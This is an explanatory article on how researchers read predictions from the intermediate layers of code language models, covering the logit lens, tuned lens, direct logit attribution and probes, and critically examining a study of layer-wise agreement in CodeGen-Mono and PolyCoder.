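# Layer-wise emergence of final predictions in code language models

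## How the intermediate layers of a code model are read

A code language model is a neural network trained wholly or largely on source code to predict the next token, a short piece of text such as `return`, `(` or a run of spaces. Code editors use these models to complete lines as a programmer types. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and several dozen in larger ones, and normally predicts from the last layer. Since 2020, researchers have also taken predictions from the intermediate layers to find out at what depth the final token first appears, whether it persists through later layers, and which kinds of code token are predicted early. Their interest is partly practical, because if a middle layer already has the right token, the software could output it and skip the remaining layers. Engineers call this an early exit.

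Standard training never scores a middle layer's vector as a prediction, so an experimenter has to choose a method, called a readout, for turning that vector into a prediction. This choice affects the measured depth at which the final prediction emerges. Most work on code models uses one or more of four readouts, all of which rely on how the model builds its output.

### From source text to next token

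A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. The most widely used tokenisers are variants of byte-pair encoding, according to *From Where Words Come* (2026), a paper on tokenisers for code. Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new item, so common strings end up as one token and rare strings as several.

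This scheme is harder to apply to code. Identifiers are long and often specific to one project, so tokenisers split them. `getUserDetails` may become `get`, `User` and `Details`, as in the example from *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025). Brackets, however, may be merged. Two closing parentheses in a row are so common that a vocabulary may hold `))` as one token, which makes it a different prediction from `)`. Indentation is part of Python's syntax, and tokenisers differ in how they split it. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) describes common splitting rules that detach the last space of a run, so that four spaces become three and one. By contrast, *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish text model whose tokeniser also had to preserve code, has eleven tokens for runs of 3 to 16 spaces.

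All the measures defined below count tokens, so their results depend on the vocabulary as well as on the layers. After `get` and `User`, for example, `Details` may be almost the only plausible next token, and a tokeniser that splits identifiers into small pieces adds many such easy positions to the average. *From Where Words Come* found that the vocabularies of common code models include tokens that rarely or never appeared in training. If one of these is the top token at a middle layer, the most likely explanation is noise.

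The model next replaces each token with a vector of $d$ numbers, $h_0$. (In the largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this work began, $d$ is 1,600 and the vocabulary has 50,257 items.) Each layer then adds to that vector twice. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, layer $\ell$ computes

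$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The survey leaves out the layer's normalisation steps to keep the formula short. $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention sub-layer, which moves information between positions. The models discussed here are decoder-only, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Attention lets an attribute name defined thirty lines up affect what follows `self.`. $\mathrm{MLP}$ is the feed-forward sub-layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

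The running vector $h_\ell$ is the residual stream. Since sub-layers only ever add to it, the vector at the top is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\right).$$

Two steps turn $h_L$ into a prediction. A final normalisation brings the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then produces one score, or logit, for each vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

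$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The distribution at each position concerns the token that comes after it. For the prefix `return self.` the prediction therefore sits at the position of the full stop.

### The logit lens

The vector has the same length at every layer, so nothing prevents anyone from applying the last two steps early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist did this in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and named the method the logit lens:

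$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

The post ran it on GPT-2 as the model processed a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The plots show the top token at every position, but only for every other one of the 48 layers to keep them readable. At a typical position, the top token started as nonsense, became roughly the right kind of token, and then matched the model's final prediction, often well before the last layer.

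It is not obvious that the lens should work. As the post points out, a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector arbitrarily at each layer. The lens would then produce meaningless output, even though no information had been lost. The post gives two reasons why real models tend not to do this. Layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so by default the coordinates keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons are plausible, but neither guarantees that the lens will work on a particular model.

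The logit lens gives the output a model would produce if all the layers after layer $\ell$ contributed nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains this most clearly. The model's true output is the normalised and unembedded sum of $h_\ell$ and everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero.

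Papers differ on whether the lens includes normalisation. Barez and colleagues write it as $W_U h_\ell$, without normalisation, while *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a toolkit that brings the method to the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, includes it. Dividing a vector by its size multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which changes how confident the readout looks but not the order of the tokens. The order can change when normalisation also applies a learned weight to each coordinate or, in some models, subtracts the mean or adds a constant. Two studies of the same model could in principle report different top tokens only because one normalises and the other doesn't.

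### Why early layers read badly

Belrose and colleagues trace the failures of the raw lens to several causes. The later layers' additions are not zero on average, and a network can come to depend on that average as a constant offset. The raw lens leaves the offset out, so the unembedding receives a vector unlike any it received in training. The same feature may also lie along one direction at layer 5 and another at layer 20, and the statistics of the residual stream differ more the further apart two layers are. Finally, a few coordinates have very large variance and appear abruptly. In Pythia 12B, an open model that EleutherAI built for this kind of study, two such coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from there on.

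The reliability of the logit lens varies considerably between models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token itself. This can mislead when reading code models, because code tokens sometimes follow copies of themselves, such as one closing bracket after another. At those positions, repeating the input token counts as a match even though the lens has not revealed a prediction.

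Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias. They averaged the probability it gives each vocabulary item over many positions and compared the result with the same average at the final layer. The two averages would match if the lens were unbiased. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in their comparison, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits on this measure.

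*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that, under the raw lens, the top tokens of early layers mostly come from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. According to the paper, this is because nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside that thousand, so a readout that fails to decode anything would also produce such tokens. A low match at layer 3 can therefore mean either that the answer is not in the vector yet or that it is there in a form the unembedding cannot use, and the raw lens cannot distinguish between the two.

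Researchers still use the method constantly, but with more reservations than in 2020. Barez and colleagues call it correlational, because decoding a token from a vector shows at most that the information can be recovered, not that later layers use it. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents such tools to non-experts, gives the same warning and adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 10. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) addresses the problem by applying the lens only to a model's last ten layers. Some of these reservations were already in the 2020 post, whose author chose the word "lens" because the method gives a partial view, and expected the vectors to hold information that token scores would miss.

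### One sub-layer at a time

The logit lens reads the running total. Because that total is a sum, one can also apply the unembedding to a single term of it, the output $\Delta h$ of one attention or feed-forward sub-layer:

$$\Delta z = W_U\,\Delta h.$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the logits after a feed-forward sub-layer equal the logits before it plus the projection of its output. Suppose a sub-layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token, `name`, and 0.5 to that of a chosen wrong token, `value` (the numbers are invented). The logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus the wrong one's, rises by 1.5, and the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5. Experimenters can use this readout to find which component wrote the answer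 into the residual stream, and the logit lens to find where the answer becomes visible.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the method direct logit attribution and writes it as $\mathrm{Norm}(\Delta h)\,W_U$, normalising each piece separately. This is adequate for listing the tokens a component favours, but the results no longer add up to the full logits, and a negligible update is scaled up to the same size as a decisive one. To compare contributions, one has to divide every piece by the scale of the full residual stream, which is fixed for a given input.

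Even then, the projection misses a sub-layer's contribution if it has no direct effect on any logit but a later layer turns it into the answer. The outputs are also hard to interpret. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for a common theme among the 30 top-scoring tokens of feed-forward outputs in GPT-2. Excluding themes of stopwords and punctuation, only 11.8% of the tokens belonged to a theme, compared with 36.7% for the individual weight vectors that a feed-forward sub-layer adds together. It is uncertain whether this comparison carries over to code, where the token to predict is very often punctuation.

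### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed to repair the raw lens by learning a correction for each layer. The tuned lens passes the vector through an affine map, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, before the ordinary logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The offset stands in for the average of the missing later additions, and the matrix undoes the drift of coordinates. The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only the map, so as to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_\ell$, averaged over many positions:

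$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\right], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when tokens that are likely under the model have low probability under the lens. Each map starts as the identity, so training begins very close to the raw lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total. The map is also fairly small. At the dimensions of the largest GPT-2, its matrix has 2.6 million entries, compared with 80 million for a new unembedding matrix at each layer.

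The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next token, so training does little to teach its map facts about code that the model lacks. Unlike the raw lens, it gives the best estimate, by an affine map, of the model's final output from the vector at a given layer. For example, if a vector marks only "just after `in`, inside a `for` header", the map can learn that such vectors usually lead to `range`, even if the model's own layers write `range` into the stream much later. Barez and colleagues make the more general objection that the learned map may hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output. One would then expect a tuned lens to show predictions emerging at earlier layers, as in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), where it moved the visible start of one computation six layers earlier.

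Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on features the model itself uses. They found the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's output, erased them one at a time inside the model, and measured how much the model's own output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. This rules out a lens that depends on features the model ignores, but not the `range` case, where the feature is real and the lens turns it into a prediction earlier than the model does.

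Reading a code model also requires choosing the text on which to train the map. Belrose and colleagues used held-out text from each model's own training distribution where they could get it, so held-out code is the natural choice for a code model. They also found that a lens trained on the general model LLaMA worked well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it. This suggests that a general model's lens may also work on a code model made from it, although further training on code may well change a model more than training on chat does.

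Barez and colleagues describe a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and co-workers introduced in 2026. It takes its matrix from the model's derivatives instead of imitating the output. The matrix averages how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final vectors at the same and later positions.

### The linear probe

A linear probe drops the model's unembedding altogether. The experimenter picks a property, labels many examples, and trains a separate classifier on the vectors of one layer:

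$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $g$ is softmax for a choice among classes. The property may be the next token, or something that is not a token at all, such as the number of brackets still open. The question is whether a linear rule can recover the chosen answer from this layer.

High probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Because the labels come from outside the model, a probe can recover an answer that the model never outputs and that no later layer uses. It can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the property, or because it has enough parameters to fit any labels. To control for this last problem, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the original score reflects the probe's ability to fit labels more than the information in the layer.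 Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the property may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

### Agreement, first match and settling

Each readout that yields tokens gives a top token for every layer and position. Turning these into a depth requires a target to compare them with, either the model's own final top token or the token that actually comes next in the file. Comparing with the model's own token measures how the model arrives at its output, right or wrong, while comparing with the actual next token measures how good a layer would be at completing code. *interpreting GPT* used the model's own token for its rank plots and said so explicitly, since the two targets are easy to confuse.

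Agreement at layer $\ell$ is the share of positions at which the layer's top token equals the model's final top token. Over $N$ positions,

$$\mathrm{agreement}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v q_{\ell,i}(v) = \arg\max_v p_i(v)\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they differ. Agreement at the last layer is 100% by construction. The same share computed against the file is accuracy, and at the last layer it equals the model's ordinary next-token accuracy.

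For a single position with target token $t$, the first-match layer is the lowest layer whose top token is $t$. The settling layer is the lowest layer from which the top token is $t$ at every later layer too. When $t$ is the model's own final token, settling is what Belrose and colleagues call prediction depth and what Geva and colleagues call saturation. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, which allows comparison between models of different size. (Some authors number layers from zero, so a difference of one between papers may mean nothing.)

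A small invented example shows how far these can come apart. A six-layer model receives `return self.` and its top tokens, from layer 1 to layer 6, are `self`, `name`, `value`, `name`, `name`, `name`. The final token is `name`. It first comes top at layer 2, a relative depth of 0.33, loses its place to `value` at layer 3, and holds from layer 4, a relative depth of 0.67. The first-match layer is 2 and the settling layer is 4. Here are three more prompts, equally invented, with the model's own final token as the target throughout:

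| Prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | First match | Settling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `return self.` | `self` | `name` | `value` | `name` | `name` | `name` | 2 | 4 |
| `for i in` | `in` | `the` | `range` | `range` | `range` | `range` | 3 | 3 |
| `print(len(x` | `x` | `)` | `)` | `))` | `)` | `))` | 4 | 6 |
| `import numpy as` | `as` | `np` | `np` | `np` | `np` | `np` | 2 | 2 |
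| Agreement | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% | | |

Agreement reaches 100% at layer 4 and then falls, because `)` replaces `))` at layer 5. The mean first-match layer is 2.75 and the mean settling layer is 3.75, so the reported result differs by one layer out of six depending on which measure is used. Agreement is never lower than the share of positions that have settled, since every settled position agrees, and never higher than the share that have matched at least once, since every position that agrees has matched. At layer 5, 75% of positions have settled, 75% agree and 100% have matched at least once. The settled and matched shares can't fall with depth, but agreement can, and when it does, some positions that matched the final prediction at an earlier layer no longer do.

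Looking only at the top token also hides near misses. At layer 3 of the first prompt, `name` may be a close second to `value`, or ten-thousandth. The target's rank, where 1 is the top token, distinguishes these cases. Top-$k$ agreement counts a position as a match if the target ranks $k$ or better, so if `name` is second, layer 3 fails at $k=1$ and passes at $k=2$. Rank is less useful for the third prompt, where `)` and `))` begin with the same character and one counts as an error only because of how the tokeniser splits the text.

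Suppose the file actually continues `return self.value`, and the model's final token is correct for the other three prompts. When predictions are compared with the file, the first prompt has its first match at layer 3 but never settles, because the last layer's prediction is wrong. Accuracy by layer is 0%, 25%, 75%, 75%, 50%, 75%. Layer 3 is as accurate as the full model, although it agrees with the full model on only half the prompts.

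The settling layer can only be identified after later layers have run. Confirming that `name` has settled at layer 4 requires running layers 5 and 6, but an early-exit system has to decide using only layer 4 or earlier, when the top token can still change. In this example, the correct token already ranked first at layer 2 but then lost that position.

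## Agreement with the final output in CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder

*Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (Haider et al., 2024) measured agreement with the final output at every layer of two code language models, CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder. Salesforce Research released CodeGen-Mono with the paper *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang et al., 2022), and Carnegie Mellon University released PolyCoder with *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (Xu, Alon et al., 2022). Each model has about 2.7 billion parameters and a residual stream of 2,560 numbers. Both have 32 layers, so a given layer number means the same relative depth in each.

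Agreement with the final output rises late in both models, most steeply in about the last quarter of the layers. PolyCoder, unlike CodeGen-Mono, also has a small early rise. Haider and colleagues use these curves to draw conclusions about the role of early layers and the effects of context length and of training on several languages. The curves support these conclusions only weakly, partly because the readout used to measure agreement covers much less of the model than a logit lens does.

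### The experiment

The input text came from 5,000 source files in each of Python, Go and Java. Haider and colleagues ran PolyCoder on all three languages and CodeGen-Mono on Python only, which makes four settings. They split the files into lines and used every prefix of every line as a separate input. If a tokeniser cuts `for i in range(10):` into `for`, `i`, `in`, `range`, `(`, `10` and `):`, that line yields seven inputs, from `for` alone to the whole line. As the paper describes it, an input doesn't include the lines above it.

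The study was mainly about feed-forward sub-layers, which by the paper's estimate hold two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and the readout reflects this. For each input and each layer, Haider and colleagues took the output of the feed-forward sub-layer alone. In the notation of *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a paper on how language models do sums, that output is (leaving out bias terms)

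$$\Delta h_\ell = \sigma(xK_\ell)\,V_\ell = \sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where $x$ is the vector entering the sub-layer and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Each column $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key, which determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the input. Each row $v_i$ of the second is a value vector, which is what that neuron adds to the residual stream when it responds. The models here have 10,240 such pairs in each layer, or 327,680 in all.

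Haider and colleagues multiplied the output by the model's unembedding matrix, applied softmax and kept the top token:

$$o_\ell = \arg\max_v\ \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\Delta h_\ell)_v.$$

They then compared $o_\ell$ with the final token. (The paper calls the vector it projects a "value vector". Taken literally, this can't be right, because value vectors are fixed weights and would give the same token whatever the code. The paper also describes the vector as the output of the second feed-forward layer, which is almost certainly what Haider and colleagues used.)

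The method is therefore what van Duijn and colleagues call direct logit attribution, not a logit lens.

### What the readout leaves out

The formula applies the unembedding matrix directly to the sub-layer's output, and the paper does not mention the final normalisation. Haider and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities are uncalibrated but say that the ranking of tokens is unaffected. Softmax does preserve the ranking, but the learned weights in the final normalisation can change it. Suppose an update adds 2 along a coordinate that favours `name` and 3 along one that favours `value`. Without the normalisation, `value` ranks first. If the normalisation multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 1, the scores become 4 and 3, and `name` ranks first. The paper gives no way of telling how often this happens in the two models.

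*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, uses a simple check to catch such problems. Its readout applies the final normalisation to the whole residual stream, so at the last layer it should reproduce the model's real output exactly, and the study confirms this for every prompt. A readout of a single sub-layer's output can't be checked this way, because that output is only one of the 65 terms that add up to the final vector in a 32-layer model.

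Leaving out the rest of the sum has a larger effect than leaving out normalisation. In the 12-layer general language model studied in *Darkness Visible* (2026), for example, "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" at every layer, although the last layer's feed-forward sub-layer slightly lowers the model's confidence in it. A logit lens would count this position as agreeing with the final output at every layer, but a readout of the last feed-forward sub-layer alone would quite possibly return another token.

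A dip in the curves of Haider and colleagues therefore means that, at that depth, the feed-forward sub-layer's output alone favours the final token at fewer positions. Under a logit lens, a dip would show that some positions had lost the final token, but here the running total may have ranked it first throughout. For this reason, the curves can't be used to find a first-match layer or a settling layer.

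The readout also omits all attention output. Code often repeats names, and a model can complete `load(config, default=` by copying a name from earlier in the line. If attention copies that name in a form the unembedding can decode directly, the right token can become the top prediction from the residual stream without any feed-forward sub-layer promoting it.

Finally, the definition of the target is ambiguous. Haider and colleagues describe it as the model's final output, but write it as $o_L$, the same symbol they use for every other layer, with $L$ the last one. Taken literally, the target is the top token of the last feed-forward sub-layer, which need not be the token the model outputs. Layer 32 would then agree with itself at every position, and the steep rise just below it would partly show that neighbouring sub-layers have similar outputs. The more natural reading is that they used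 the model's real output and were loose with the symbol. They report that agreement in CodeGen-Mono rises up to the second-last layer, but this doesn't settle the question, because the plot could omit layer 32 as trivially 100%, or agreement could fall at the end.

### The curves

The paper's text gives the layers at which each curve in its plots turns, but no percentages.

| Setting | Lower layers | Middle layers | Upper layers |
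| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen-Mono, Python | No agreement up to layer 15 | Some at layer 16, then a drop until layer 20 | Slow rise to layer 28 or 29, then a steep one |
| PolyCoder, Python | A little, up to layer 5 | Lower, but never zero | Slow rise after layer 20, steep after 25 |
| PolyCoder, Go | Some, up to layer 7 | Lower, but never zero | Slow rise after layer 20, steep after 25 |
| PolyCoder, Java | Some in the first layers | Lower until layer 20 | Slow rise after layer 20, steep in the last four |

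Without percentages, PolyCoder's early rise could be 2% or 20% of positions, and readers can't compare the heights of the two models' curves at a given layer, such as layer 28. Haider and colleagues call the late rises exponential but report no fit, so the word seems to mean only that the curves are steep. They also note that the curve reaches similar heights across PolyCoder's last few layers but keeps rising sharply from layer to layer in CodeGen-Mono's.

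The late rise in agreement is the most believable part of the result. It appears in all four settings, starting at a relative depth of about 0.8 in PolyCoder and 0.9 in CodeGen-Mono. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports a similar pattern outside code, using a more complete readout. In its 28-layer model, the probability of the target word stays close to zero for the first 22 layers and then climbs. The depths match only roughly, since this is the probability of one chosen word rather than agreement on the top token. Still, the similarity makes it less likely that the late rise in the two code models is an artifact of reading feed-forward outputs alone.

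The early rise in PolyCoder is harder to assess. It has much the same shape in Python, Go and Java, which suggests that it comes from the model or its vocabulary and not from the syntax of one language. (Early rises have several possible explanations, in code models and elsewhere, and these curves can't choose between them.)

CodeGen-Mono's lower half is also odd, because zero is a very low score. A readout that always returned the same common token would still agree sometimes. If the model's final token were `(` at 5% of positions, again an invented figure, a readout that always returned `(` would score 5%. Agreement too small to see in a plot, for fifteen layers in a row, means that the top tokens of those sub-layers are hardly ever tokens that the model outputs when it reads Python. It is more likely that the unembedding matrix can't decode what these sub-layers write than that their top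 tokens are early drafts of the prediction.

### "Thinking" layers

Haider and colleagues interpret the low agreement differently. They describe early layers as akin to "thinking" layers, which process the input without directly affecting the output, and later layers as the ones that matter for predicting the next token.

Some of this is reasonable because, as *PatchLens* points out, a model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. But the experiment showed only that a particular readout of the early layers does not return the final token. It did not test whether later layers use what the early layers write, so the result is consistent with early layers doing essential preparatory work or contributing very little.

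PolyCoder's curves are also a problem for the account. Haider and colleagues take low agreement to mark the layers that "think" in CodeGen-Mono. The same rule would place PolyCoder's "thinking" between about layers 7 and 20, and would mean that its first few layers are more involved in the output than the ones above them. Haider and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and it would be a strange one.

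The lack of early agreement is probably due in part to the readout. *Darkness Visible* compared a logit lens with a tuned lens on 204,800 tokens, scoring both against the real next token. At the first layer, the logit lens was right on 3.0% of tokens and the tuned lens on 9.0%. At the sixth layer, they were right on 8.6% and 16.2%, and at the last layer both were right on 39.0%. In the lower half of that model, the logit lens, which is untrained, was therefore right on about half as many tokens as the tuned lens, or fewer. Haider and colleagues also used an untrained readout, and theirs had less information because they applied it to the output of one sub-layer instead of the residual stream. Another experiment applied a tuned lens to PolyCoder, which allows a more direct comparison.

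Even with the tuned lens correction, accuracy in the 12-layer model more than doubled between the sixth layer and the last. A better readout would probably raise the lower part of the curves for the two code models but still leave a late rise.

Testing the "thinking" account would require changing the model's computation. One could subtract an early sub-layer's output from only the final residual stream, so that later layers still receive it. If the prediction barely changes, the sub-layer has little direct effect on it. One could then remove the output at its source, so that later layers no longer receive it. If the prediction now changes a lot, later layers depend on that output, and "thinking" is a fair but loose description. If the prediction barely changes in either case, the sub-layer was unimportant for that prediction.

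### Short and long prefixes

Haider and colleagues then split the results by context size, their term for the number of tokens in the prefix. They plotted agreement as heatmaps of layer against length, from 1 to 89 tokens for CodeGen-Mono and up to 184 or 188 for PolyCoder, depending on the language. In all four settings, even the first layer sometimes agrees with the final output when the prefix is very short. As prefixes get longer, agreement becomes limited to the upper layers. In CodeGen-Mono, only layers after 18 still agree. PolyCoder shows the same pattern, except that it also has a band of agreement around layers 4 to 6 at every length.

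That band appears with long prefixes as well as short ones, so the early rise in the averaged curves can't come only from very short inputs.

For CodeGen-Mono, the heatmap and the averaged curve are difficult to reconcile. The curve shows no agreement before layer 16, yet the heatmap shows some in the first layers when the prefix is short. Short prefixes are not rare in this data set. If every line had ten tokens, each would produce ten inputs, and one-token prefixes would make up a tenth of the total. If layer 1 agreed with the final output on 30% of those, its average agreement would be at least 3%. Either the agreement on short prefixes is very slight and the heatmap's colours make it look larger, or the curve is only approximately zero before layer 16.

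Haider and colleagues suggest this is because long contexts make the task harder. With a short prefix, the model may only need to complete a keyword or a common sequence of tokens (an n-gram), which low layers can do, while a long prefix requires an understanding of meaning that only higher layers have. They acknowledge that this seems counter-intuitive, since a longer context also gives the model more information.

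Their design can't separate the length of the context from the place in the line. Every input starts at the beginning of a line, so a prefix of three tokens always predicts the fourth token and a prefix of forty always predicts the forty-first. Different kinds of token occur in these places. Lines tend to open with indentation, keywords and familiar names, and to end with arguments and closing brackets. In

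`return json.dumps(payload, indent=2)`

the token after `return` is a name, and the last one is a parenthesis that depends on a bracket opened several tokens earlier. If closing brackets become readable only in high layers, agreement will move upwards along the line even if length itself has no effect.

Fewer lines also contribute as the prefix gets longer, since only lines of at least 80 tokens have an 80-token prefix. Lines that long are unusual in ordinary code, and many are probably lists of constants, long strings or function signatures with a dozen parameters. The right-hand side of each heatmap is therefore based on a small, unrepresentative sample.

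One-token prefixes are also a special case. Attention has no earlier positions to use, so the whole 32-layer model only maps one token to a fixed next token. A low layer can match that mapping without being good at predicting code. At several points the paper wrongly describes such a match as an accurate prediction, but agreement compares a layer's prediction with the model's final output, not with the next token in the file.

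A separate experiment in the same paper gives the n-gram explanation some support. For every key in both models, Haider and colleagues collected the 50 prefixes that activated it most strongly. They searched these prefixes with regular expressions for particular libraries and constructs, then inspected about 15 to 25 keys per layer for each. Keys in low layers mostly responded to particular words, such as `frame` in layer 1 and `assert` in layer 7 of CodeGen-Mono. Higher keys responded to looser themes, such as mathematics in layer 14, where one of the triggers was an equation in a comment. The boundary was not sharp, since one PolyCoder key in layer 8 already responded to different ways of reporting errors in Java.

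If low layers respond mainly to keywords and fixed sequences, they might well complete `for i in` with `range`. But a neuron's key determines only what activates it, and the token it promotes depends on its value vector, which this experiment did not examine. A neuron that responds to `frame` may therefore not raise the score of the token that usually follows `frame`. Even if the explanation is right for short prefixes, it doesn't show that long prefixes need higher layers because of their length.

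A better test would keep the predicted token fixed and vary what comes before it. For example, one could read each layer's prediction for the token after `np.` in a particular line with no preceding lines, then with five, then with fifty. The position in the line and the kind of token would stay the same, so any change in the layer where the final prediction emerges would come from the added context. This would also be closer to real code completion, where the model usually has much of the file above the cursor.

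### One training language or several

CodeGen-Mono is the "monolingual" member of its family, while PolyCoder was trained on twelve languages. Haider and colleagues suggest that this is why the two models' curves differ. But they compare only one model of each kind, and the two differ in many other ways, any of which would explain the result equally well.

| | CodeGen-Mono | PolyCoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
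| Training data | Mostly English text, then six programming languages, then Python | Twelve programming languages, mixed |
| Tokens processed in training | About 650 billion | 39 billion |
| Vocabulary | GPT-2's, with added tokens for runs of spaces and tabs | New, built from a sample of the code |
| Order within a layer | Attention and feed-forward side by side | Attention first, as in GPT-2 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | None listed |
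| HumanEval, first attempt | 23.7% | 5.6% |

(The 650 billion is the number of training steps multiplied by the batch size. HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with tests.)

The label "monolingual" is misleading. Nijkamp and colleagues trained the model first on a large collection of mainly English text, then on C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python, and finally on Python alone. The last stage accounts for 150,000 of 650,000 steps. CodeGen-Mono was therefore trained on a good deal of Go and Java, and Haider and colleagues could have run it on both, which would have made the comparison with PolyCoder more even.

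PolyCoder's training was also incomplete. Xu and colleagues had the resources for less than half of the standard 320,000 steps, and the model's error on held-out code was still falling when they stopped. They describe the model as under-fitted. An early rise could therefore come from incomplete training, and disappear with more steps, as plausibly as it could come from mixing languages.

The order of the sub-layers matters especially for this readout. In PolyCoder, the feed-forward sub-layer receives the attention output from the same layer. In CodeGen-Mono, the two sub-layers run in parallel, so the feed-forward sub-layer can use that information only from the next layer on. This difference alone could shift a feature by one layer, but is unlikely to shift it by five.

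The vocabularies may matter more. In the same paper, Haider and colleagues report how often each model predicts the next token correctly. On Python lines that don't use NumPy, a numerical library, CodeGen-Mono is right 61.5% of the time and PolyCoder 80.2%, which is surprising because CodeGen-Mono solves about four times as many HumanEval problems. The order reverses directly after `np.`, where the model has to choose a function name (61.1% for CodeGen-Mono and 55.2% for PolyCoder), and after `torch.` (59.3% and 54.6%). One explanation is that PolyCoder's vocabulary splits ordinary Python into more tokens that are easy to predict. The longest Python prefixes are 184 tokens for PolyCoder and 89 for CodeGen-Mono, which fits this explanation if both heatmaps use the same lines. PolyCoder may instead have seen some of the test code during training. In either case, the two agreement curves average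 over different mixes of easy and hard positions, and a larger share of easy positions could by itself raise agreement in low layers.

The CodeGen family allows a much better comparison. Nijkamp and colleagues also released CodeGen-Multi, the model from before the Python-only stage, which has the same size and architecture as CodeGen-Mono. If Multi shows an early rise and Mono does not, the Python-only stage removed it. That stage also added 150,000 training steps, so a strict test would need a third model trained for those extra steps on the six-language mixture.

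No one appears to have run this comparison or repeated the original measurement on code models from 2025 or 2026. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues decode the intermediate layers of two newer models based on Llama during translation between programming languages. They examine which languages the decoded tokens belong to, but not the depth at which those tokens match the final output.

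## Keywords and identifiers in PolyCoder under a tuned lens

Haider and colleagues' curves average over all kinds of code tokens. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on User and Language Defined Elements*, Mekkes (2023) separated the tokens that a programming language defines, such as `else` and `=`, from the names that programmers choose. Mekkes used a smaller version of PolyCoder than Haider and colleagues did, with 400 million parameters and 24 layers, and decoded each layer's vector with a tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction. Predictions typically became correct at about layer 6 for language-defined tokens and about layer 8 for user-defined tokens.

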